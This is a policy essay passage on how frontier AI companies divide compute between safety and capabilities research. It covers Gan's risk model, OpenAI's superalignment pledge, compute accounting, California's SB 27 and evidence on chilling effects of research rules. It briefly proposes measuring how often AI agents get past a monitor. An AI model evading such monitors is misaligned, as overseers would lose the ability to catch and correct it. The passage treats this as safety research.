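The main results use the smallest of these limits, 11.5%, which is worth about two months of service. A constant safety share of 14.8%, with customers bearing the entire sacrifice, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the share can change over time, the same sacrifice lowers it to 51%. Under this plan, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research, reduces the share in steps, and is back at 5% when capability is halfway to the endpoint. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the plan lowers it to 14%.

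A simple schedule achieves most of the gain. Giving safety 25.8% for roughly the first year and 5% afterwards reaches 52%. Early safety research does more because its results protect against everything that comes later, including the last few months, when most of the danger arrives. Customers also lose less from early safety research, because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

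Economic models of long-run growth tend to imply the opposite, that society should spend more on safety as it gets richer. Gan traces the disagreement to three assumptions: that a unit of service counts the same at every date, that the danger ends when the scenario does, and that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the number of chips. The last is debatable, because if an experiment on a frontier model needs a minimum number of chips, a third of a small supply may not be enough. If safety learning grows with the number of chips, there is less reason to spend early.

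This suggests that the right share may be high for a while and then fall. If so, a fixed legal target, such as one-third, would be too low at the start and too high near the end.

### Whether customers or capabilities research should pay

The 2023 demand that one-third of research budgets go to safety didn't specify where the money should come from. Under the constant plan that customers pay for, capabilities research keeps 50% of compute while safety rises to 14.8%. This raises safety's share of research compute from 9% to 23% with no slowdown.

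Taking chips from customers worsens their service now, while taking chips from capabilities research worsens it later by delaying both better models and the day when capabilities research frees its chips. At the 11.5% limit, Gan finds that it is better to take the chips from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the endpoint. Below that share, capabilities research should give up some chips as well. At 45%, for example, the best constant plan cuts capabilities research to 40.7% of compute and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 55%.

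The answer changes under several conditions:

- When customers may lose more than about 30% of their service, capabilities research should pay too, even if customers could use every freed chip. Customers have so little compute left by then that losing more hurts badly.
- When capabilities research already takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it a little costs so little time that it should pay.
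- When research speed responds strongly to compute, delay is expensive and customers should pay.
- When extra service quickly loses its value to customers, taking chips from them soon becomes painful, so capabilities research should pay.

Anthropic's accounts show how unstable this can be. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore took at least 62% in 2025, a minimum just below the 64% line, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, which is above it. Gan concludes that on the 2026 figures Anthropic should take its extra safety compute from capabilities research. But everything else includes free users and other internal use, so research's share could still be below the line.

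The value of extra service matters even more, but the evidence on it is indirect. In the baseline, service value rises with the square root of the compute and model quality that customers get. If it rises with the fourth root instead, capabilities research should be worthwhile no matter what customers could use later. Gan cites estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI output, which suggest that the value of extra service falls very quickly. But these are short-run estimates, and businesses may find more uses for the models over a few years.

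### What capability spillover changes

Gan also tries versions in which a unit of safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capabilities compute, the same rate that the AI Futures Project assumes. In the equal split, this spillover brings the endpoint forward from month 21.5 to month 20.5, by this reference's own calculation, which removes almost a third of the delay. Getting the full delay would require a compute cap that accounted for the spillover.

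At this rate, spillover from safety research barely raises the chance of catastrophe. With 50% for capabilities and 14.5% for safety, the chance is 58.1% without spillover and 58.7% with it.

Spillover has a larger effect on how much compute society can give to safety. When safety research also brings better models sooner, customers lose less service, so a regulator who knew this could give safety more compute within the same limit. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by another 5.4 percentage points. Gan tries 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, choosing a fixed split early is at most 0.28 points worse than the best fixed split for that version. With spillover, it can be as much as 8.4 points worse.

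The size of the spillover is therefore probably the most important thing for a regulator to learn before choosing a split, so the difficulty of telling safety research from capabilities research matters in practice. But the model was run only with spillover rates of zero and one-fifth, so the finding doesn't cover a safety project that advances capabilities almost as much as ordinary capabilities research does. Such a project could do real harm.

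### The case for speed

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) questions whether delay helps at all. Some danger comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. If development stops, that risk continues every year, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster development shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in five years instead of ten cuts the total risk from about 1% to 0.5%.

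Their second argument is that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and their future more, so they will give up more to protect it. Danger may therefore rise with technology at first and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. In an illustrative simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in their revised version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

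This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it applies less to moving compute from capabilities to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve at a rate independent of other technology, and faster progress in dangerous technology makes survival impossible. They also note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Shifting compute towards safety research is a similarly selective change.

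They also concede that speed may not matter when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new model is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, pulling faster doesn't change the chance of surviving six pulls. The benefit from wealth also depends on governments turning a richer public's concern into sensible policy, and they say a bad enough policy failure could reverse the result.

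Gan's hazard equation borrows Trammell and Aschenbrenner's division into state risk and step risk, which makes the disagreement easier to locate. Slower capabilities research keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer, which is the harm they describe, but it also gives the company more time to learn about safety before it reaches the next level. In the baseline, evaluated at the constant plan that customers pay for, the benefit of that learning is over five times the harm from the extra exposure. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, the harm is larger than the benefit, and slowing down increases the risk.

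### The inputs nobody has measured

The productivity of safety research is also an assumption, based on forecasters' judgement. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a judgement that a stricter regime would lower it to 40%. Gan models that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same drop.

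If safety research worked only a quarter as well and the underlying dangers were the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9%. Raising safety's share to 14.5% would lower that chance only to 96.8%. If danger continued at its full level after the endpoint, the same plan would leave the chance above 99%. The comparisons between policies are more reliable than the estimated levels of risk. For example, starting from 25% or even 5% instead of 75% doesn't change whether customers or capabilities research should pay.

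The square root is also a guess. In the equal split, safety research has 5.5 times its usual compute. Learning would run 1.2 times as fast if the exponent were 0.2 instead of one-half, and 3.25 times as fast if the part that uses compute grew in proportion to compute. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, learning would run only 1.13 times as fast, even with the square root. Each assumption implies a different best share, and no published experiment rules any of them out.

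The model also covers only one company. Race models focus on how rivals react to each other, but this one represents rivals only by the 12-month deadline. If competitors sped up whenever the company slowed down, delay would protect people less than the tables indicate.

Jones's model has a simpler form of the same weakness, since its answer depends on what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and nobody has tried spending anything like that much. To test the predictions, Gan would want a measure of how fast particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. A company could get one for less money, perhaps by estimating how often agents get past a monitor, doubling the compute for improving the monitor, and estimating again. A few such results would help more in finding the right share than making any of these models more precise.

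## Ways to raise safety's share by pledge, public money or law

Nobody has measured the best share for safety research, but a company at 6% can pledge to start raising its share without knowing where to stop. Governments can also pay for safety research themselves, or pass laws that limit capabilities research, as a California senator proposed in December 2026.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for use over the next four years.

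The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In a Fortune report that month, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work said that its compute had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

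Outsiders could rely only on these accounts, because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team used. The pledge was also ambiguous. It could mean a fifth of that compute in each of the four years, or a fifth in total, which averages a twentieth a year. "Secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and other teams' safety work might count toward the fifth.

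Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised compute would soon have been a small part of its total, because the promise was for a share of the compute it had in 2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of its July 2023 compute is only 5% of its total a year later and less than 0.1% by July 2027. For outsiders to be able to check a promise, the company must commit to a share of its current compute, define what counts and publish the figure regularly. Anthropic has published an estimate of 6% for one week in July 2026, but this is a measurement, not a promise.

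### Public money

Governments already fund safety institutes, which mostly test models and do their own research. Governments also give grants to outside researchers and buy computers for universities. The sums vary a lot, and some of the tools people discuss don't exist yet.

| Tool | Example | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million to start | Began as a taskforce in 2023 |
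| Safety institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Launched in 2024 |
| Grants | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | $20 million | Launched in 2023 |
| Grants | The Alignment Project, led by Britain's institute | £15 million at launch | Launched in 2025 |
| Public compute | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million | Opened in 2025 |
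| Public compute | US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years, as a federal task force proposed | Pilot began in 2024 |
| Public compute | CalCompute, in California | No amount in the law | In design |
| Tax credit | A credit for safety research alone | None | Idea only |
| Levy | A charge on chips or capabilities spending that pays for safety research | None | Idea only |

The grants are tiny beside what the companies spend. Gan's figure for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 comes to roughly $60 million a day. The Alignment Project's £15 million (about $20 million) would have covered about eight hours of that. That much money can pay for many researchers and small experiments, but not for a frontier training run.

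Public compute would help with the shortage of chips, but none of the three projects in the table is only for safety. A university team could also use them to invent a better training method. The California Legislature (2025) set up a consortium to design CalCompute as part of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). If the state then funds CalCompute, it could reserve part of it for safety projects.

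Tax credits have a similar problem. The United States and Britain already give companies credits for research, but capabilities research qualifies too, so the credits make both kinds cheaper and give companies no reason to shift money to safety. A 25% credit for safety research alone would give them a reason, by reducing the cost of a $100 million safety programme to $75 million. But companies could also claim it for safety research they had planned anyway, or for capabilities research they relabelled as safety.

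A levy on AI chips would be fairly easy to collect because few companies sell them, but it would also make every safety experiment more expensive. A levy on capabilities spending would avoid this. At 1%, a company that spends $20 billion a year on capabilities research would pay $200 million, ten times what the Alignment Project had at launch. This would hardly slow the company down, so nearly all of the benefit would depend on how the government spent the money. But the tax office would have to know how much of a company's spending went to capabilities research, as would a regulator enforcing a compute cap.

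### Accounting for compute

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could produce that figure. First, it logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code, the data, any AI agent that started the job, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For a customer's request, the company logs the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the result later feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

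The company then adds up the hours. Because chips differ in power, it converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. An hour on a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else, using Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities compute. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet switched on.

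Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. Larsen and Dean want companies to start by putting these disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial reports. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

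Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to cheat while the figures are only for information, but a cap would give it a strong reason. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. Of the errors that can happen without intent to deceive, Larsen and Dean worry most about companies running capabilities research on another firm's chips or classifying it as something else. They suggest requiring companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

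With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, its research would then go about 18% faster than the cap intended, which a regulator could probably accept. But the same error would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share, so these accounts would be much more useful for enforcing a cap on capabilities research than for showing whether safety research had grown from 6% to 9%.

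Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. If it cut that share to 15% while its total compute doubled every six months, its research compute would return to its original level in just under 13 months. After that, research would still be slower than without the cap, but the company would be using more compute for it than before the cap.

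### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research without limiting how many chips it may use. Amodei proposes in a November 2026 essay that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the period much longer.

The delay comes from keeping researchers on older tools. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and each one makes research 50% faster than the last. A 60-day wait keeps its researchers one model behind, so they always work at two-thirds of the speed the newest model would allow.

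Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, presumably because being one model behind slows progress more once AI does the research. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company that improved its model in many small steps might avoid much of the wait.

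Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland calculates that if the company kept to a wait of that length throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also delayed a pre-training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates with his model that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's other research carried on in the meantime, and some of it could use the chips that the run would have needed.

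A waiting period still requires compute accounts. In his earlier post on disclosures, Lifland points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. To verify that nobody used the newest model for research, an auditor therefore has to know what all the chips were doing.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker put both ideas into a bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsor it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it.

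The bill covers "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have spent over $1 billion on frontier research, including compute and pay, in the past 12 months. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

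From 1 April 2027, these companies would face two limits:

- A compute cap would set the largest percentage of their compute that they may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A research delay would begin each time a company changed a frontier model's weights. Until it ended, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models.

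The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank, so nobody yet knows how much it would slow a company down. Lifland and colleagues hope for "a year or so", which they call quite optimistic.

Restarting the delay with every change of weights stops companies from avoiding it through many small improvements. But a company that retrained a model to correct bad behaviour could not use it for research until the delay had passed again, so it might put off the correction.

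The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also slow AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

The companies would publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much employees say AI speeds up their work. But the bill doesn't require independent verification of these reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. If compute doubles every six months, a company will have eight times as much by then.

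Lifland and colleagues object most to the fact that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve so fast that a new model just below that threshold can already outperform a larger one that is several months old. A company could therefore do its research with new small models while it waited for permission to use the big ones, and perhaps avoid the cap as well. They recommend removing or revising this exemption.

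They also worry about outsourcing. A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and the results might get back to the developer. Another problem is that each company is free to count operations by whichever method makes its research share look smallest.

Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. A million dollars a day is about a sixtieth of Anthropic's daily spending on compute and infrastructure, so whether the fines matter will depend on the percentage.

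One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that fully automates AI research, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, a new law might come too late even if it started in April, which would be extremely fast.

Some employees of the affected companies welcomed the bill. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI support it and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would back it. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon supports other parts of the bill but is worried about capping a fraction of compute. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but says he would not have done so a year earlier because he would have worried too much that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

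The bill may never take effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it. California lawmakers also proposed a stricter measure on the same day as the bill, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

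### Slowing down or pausing

In the September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down because even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent them on alignment. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would check that they did. He rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that AI will do a great deal of good, and that people can build it safely. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

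The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down alone and needs an agreement with China. The pause Lifland wants is meant to allow time for the talks and to show China that the United States is serious.

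The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and neither has measurements to support its estimate. If two years of work would be enough, a domestic slowdown might be sufficient, and a pause would risk the American lead for little benefit. If alignment takes ten years, a domestic slowdown mostly postpones the problem.

The usual objection to both plans is that China would gain. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that slowing down unilaterally doesn't work, because a country that does so gives up part of its lead and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

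The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, and they may steal American methods and models. Weaker American models would leave them with less to copy. If a one-year delay in the United States also delayed China by six months, the American lead would shrink by six months instead of twelve. The effect seems real, but nobody has shown how large it is, and it will get smaller as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

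Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and supports the three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass for this purpose. The argument is good for a delay of a few months but gets weaker as the delay approaches the length of the US lead, which is why Lifland, who wants a much longer delay, considers a deal so important.

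American rivals are less of a problem if the same law covers all the leading companies. SB 27 wouldn't limit a smaller company's capabilities research, but the company would probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year to catch up, and the law would then cover it too. The outsourcing loophole is more worrying, because it would let money and newly trained models go to firms that the law doesn't cover.

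The other main objection is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, some people would die because of a one-year delay. Supporters of slowing down have to argue that the lower risk of a catastrophe outweighs this harm, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely has good reason to disagree with them.

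The loss would still be smaller than that from a year without AI. SB 27 would let companies sell a new model during the research delay, and a compute cap would leave more chips for customers, so doctors and scientists could use existing models more. But they would have to wait for later models, which may be the ones needed for difficult diseases.

Many Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, which josefely cites, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Some of the 64% may have been thinking about jobs or electricity rather than loss of control, and the question didn't cover what they would give up for a slower pace.

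### Where the freed chips would go

A slowdown doesn't by itself produce more safety research. In the second of Larsen and Dean's example disclosures, capabilities research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers, about 7 to misuse classifiers and about 7 to all other research. Safety research therefore gets less than a sixth of the freed compute, and possibly much less, since the last portion may also cover other kinds of research.

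A real company would have strong reasons to do the same. Using compute to serve customers brings in revenue, unlike using it for safety experiments. A percentage cap adds another reason, because a company that doubles its total compute is allowed to double its capabilities research. The way to do more research is then to earn more from customers and buy more chips.

A minimum for safety would change this, and SB 27 would allow one from July 2027. A minimum's effect would depend on its level. The AI Futures Project earlier suggested around 5%. A company that already gives safety 6% of its research compute would meet that without doing more, if the regulator also measured safety's share of research compute. If the regulator counted all compute, including what customers use, the company would probably have to give safety more. A higher minimum would bring back the problem of relabelled projects.

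The research delay might help safety teams even without a minimum, because during it they could use the newest model and capabilities researchers could not. Companies usually use a new model to build the next one before anyone has finished studying it, and the delay would reverse that order. But it wouldn't give safety teams the chips and people they would need to make use of those weeks.

Less competitive pressure might also help. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, as saying that companies mostly neglect basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind. If that is the real reason, limiting all of them at once should free some time for safety. But Geoffrey Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them, and if he is right,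 they might put the time into products instead. The monthly reports would give the first evidence of how companies used the time, although no independent evaluator would have to check the reports until October 2028.

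## What a chilling effect is, and what past rules did to research in other fields

A chilling effect is the loss of permitted research because people fear, or cannot judge, how officials will apply a rule. A compute cap like the one in SB 27 would slow capabilities research on purpose, but critics of regulation also fear for research that lawmakers never meant to restrict.

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. People who aren't sure whether a law covers what they want to say may keep quiet, even if a court would have protected them. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) collects several legal definitions, most of which describe a law that deters protected speech as a side effect. One definition also includes people who conform to what they think others expect. Under that definition, a scientist who avoids a topic because it has become unpopular has been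 chilled, even if no rule is involved.

Chilling is hard to prove because it consists of things people didn't do. The US Supreme Court has never settled how much evidence of it a person needs. In 1972 it dismissed a complaint that army surveillance was deterring lawful protest, but in other cases it has struck down laws solely because they might chill speech. Chilling is also hard to prove in research, because an abandoned project usually leaves no record and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to exaggerate what the rule has deterred.

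A rule can reduce or change research in several other ways, which people often call chilling too.

| Effect | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Chilling effect | People drop research that the rule permits | A university cancels a study of jailbreaks because its lawyers can't tell whether a law against assisting cyberattacks covers publishing them |
| Ban | People drop research that the rule forbids | A company stops training a model to design more dangerous viruses |
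| Compliance cost | The research continues but takes more time or money | A developer assigns two engineers to write a report that the law requires |
| Move abroad | The same research happens elsewhere | A start-up moves its training team from Berlin to Singapore |
| Shift of topic | Researchers do other work instead | A doctoral student switches from deceptive models to medical imaging |
| Intended slowing | Lawmakers get the reduction they wanted | A frontier developer runs fewer capabilities experiments under a compute cap |

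One decision can belong in two rows. If the student switches topics for fear of a rule that doesn't cover deceptive models, the switch also counts as chilling, and the net loss is the value of the old project minus the value of the new one. A country's output of papers could fall for any of these reasons, and statistics seldom show which, so most studies measure a mixture of them.

### How a rule deters people it doesn't cover

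Suppose a permitted project is worth $300,000 to a university, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that a regulator will decide the rule covers it. If the fine is $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the university goes ahead. If the fine is $20 million, the expected loss is $400,000 and the university drops the project, even though everyone involved thinks it is almost certainly legal. Clearer wording that cut the chance to 0.1% would bring the expected loss back to $20,000 without changing the fine.

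The university also has little reason to count the public benefit, so a small legal risk may stop a valuable project. Lawyers have a further reason for caution, because they may get the blame for approving a project that ends in a fine, but hardly anyone notices when they block a good one.

The laws Congress passed after the anthrax letters of 2001 created many of these conditions for scientists working on dangerous pathogens. The US National Academies say the USA PATRIOT Act made it illegal to possess a biological agent "for any inappropriate reason". The Act allows possession that is reasonably justified by genuine research, but a scientist with old samples in a freezer still has to guess what a prosecutor would consider reasonable.

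The penalties were criminal. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record. Prominent bioscientists sounded afraid after the first prosecutions. The student's case could easily have chilled scientists whose work was legal, though it isn't itself an example of chilling, because the law did cover what he did.

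Approvals also slowed. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, got clearance for its highest-security laboratory in about a month. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that by 2010 a new worker needed six to nine months to get into even the next level down. For a doctoral student with three years of funding, nine months is a quarter of that time. Such a student might well pass over a topic that probably needs no clearance for one that clearly needs none.

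Institutions can be more cautious than the rules require. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reports that Hensley's institute suspended its work on the controlled pathogens in February 2009 after finding problems in its inventory. The institute had reason to be careful, since the FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters had worked there. But the suspension stopped experiments whose own records may have been in order.

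### Limits on public money

The best measurements of how a rule affected a field of science come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on the cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. Private and state funding remained unrestricted.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. It did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. This comparison accounts for the growth of science outside the United States. If American papers citing the stem-cell work fell from 100 to 60 for every 100 foreign ones, while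 the ratio for RNA interference stayed the same, the estimated loss would be 40%.

American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was statistically indistinguishable from the expected level. These losses are relative to other countries, some of which were increasing their support for the field, so American research may have shrunk less in absolute terms.

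The drop in 2001 is the most likely to include a chilling effect. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so many of that year's papers would have come from work that began before August. In those months, scientists didn't know what the new president would decide, and the administration had frozen the grant applications it had received. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research in the early 2000s, and they can't separate the two effects.

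Later losses had more to do with compliance. Scientists who used new cell lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from federally funded work. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other things. Some researchers probably also switched to adult or animal stem cells. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with research in those fields, they found a significant American decline only in 2002 and 2003.

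The 25 leading American universities lost about 33% on average and recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46%. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no loss after that. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

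### Paperwork on every sample

Research on dangerous pathogens produced fewer papers per dollar after the new laws. In a 2010 analysis, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. Casman told Grant that each $1 million of funding had produced about 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the number for Ebola fell from 14 to six.

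Scientists told Casman's team that they had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Most of this is the burden of compliance, since the rules did cover these scientists.

The rules probably account for only part of the fivefold increase, because Congress greatly increased funding at the same time. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers only doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80% even if no rule changes. New laboratories are expensive and can take years to produce any papers.

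By most other measures the field grew, with more papers each year, more new authors and more organisations working together. But authors left at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen in research on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the team used for comparison. Collaboration with foreign scientists shrank in anthrax research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The strictest controls mostly didn't apply to that work, so the decline may be the clearest sign of chilling in the analysis, though the scientists could have had other reasons to stop working together.

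The lost work could have included research on countermeasures to biological attack, the danger that worried Congress. The review *Pathogen Security* cites a warning that the controls might hinder such research and so leave society more vulnerable.

### Rules that are expensive even when they are clear

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses tax and patent records for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 to examine whether these requirements discourage innovation.

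Larger firms are generally more likely to have patents, but the share of firms with patents drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what firms did when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as if they were reluctant to grow.

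Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. Most of the loss comes from firms above the threshold, whose innovations earn them less. The rules reduce only incremental patents, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

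Aghion and colleagues say the dip below the threshold suggests a chilling effect. Strictly speaking, it isn't one, because the firms know exactly what will happen at 50 employees and are avoiding a compliance cost. But the result shows a risk in using a sharp numerical threshold to avoid vagueness, as many AI laws do. If the burden jumps at the threshold, it can deter firms that are still below it.

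The evidence on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is more mixed. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023), the best study of its effect on innovation, uses Germany's innovation survey to compare how firms changed after the law with how similar firms changed. Firms shifted substantially from radical to incremental innovation. Reorganising their data helped them improve existing products, but complying left them less capacity to develop entirely new ones. In France, regulation discouraged incremental patents instead, so there seems to be no general rule about which kind of innovation it discourages.

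*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a more dramatic effect. It examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concludes that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and poor apps at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law applied there too. The critics don't deny that the law made some apps unviable, but their objection is strong enough that the one-third figure shouldn't count for much.

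Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers is more useful evidence of chilling, because it covered their motives. One in 11 had finished an app but decided not to launch it. Among their problems, 36% listed not knowing the regulation's details. One developer had removed several small apps to minimise the risk, blaming an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". But 85% mentioned administrative burdens, so the work of complying was a more common complaint than not knowing the rules. The survey also missed developers who had already left the business.

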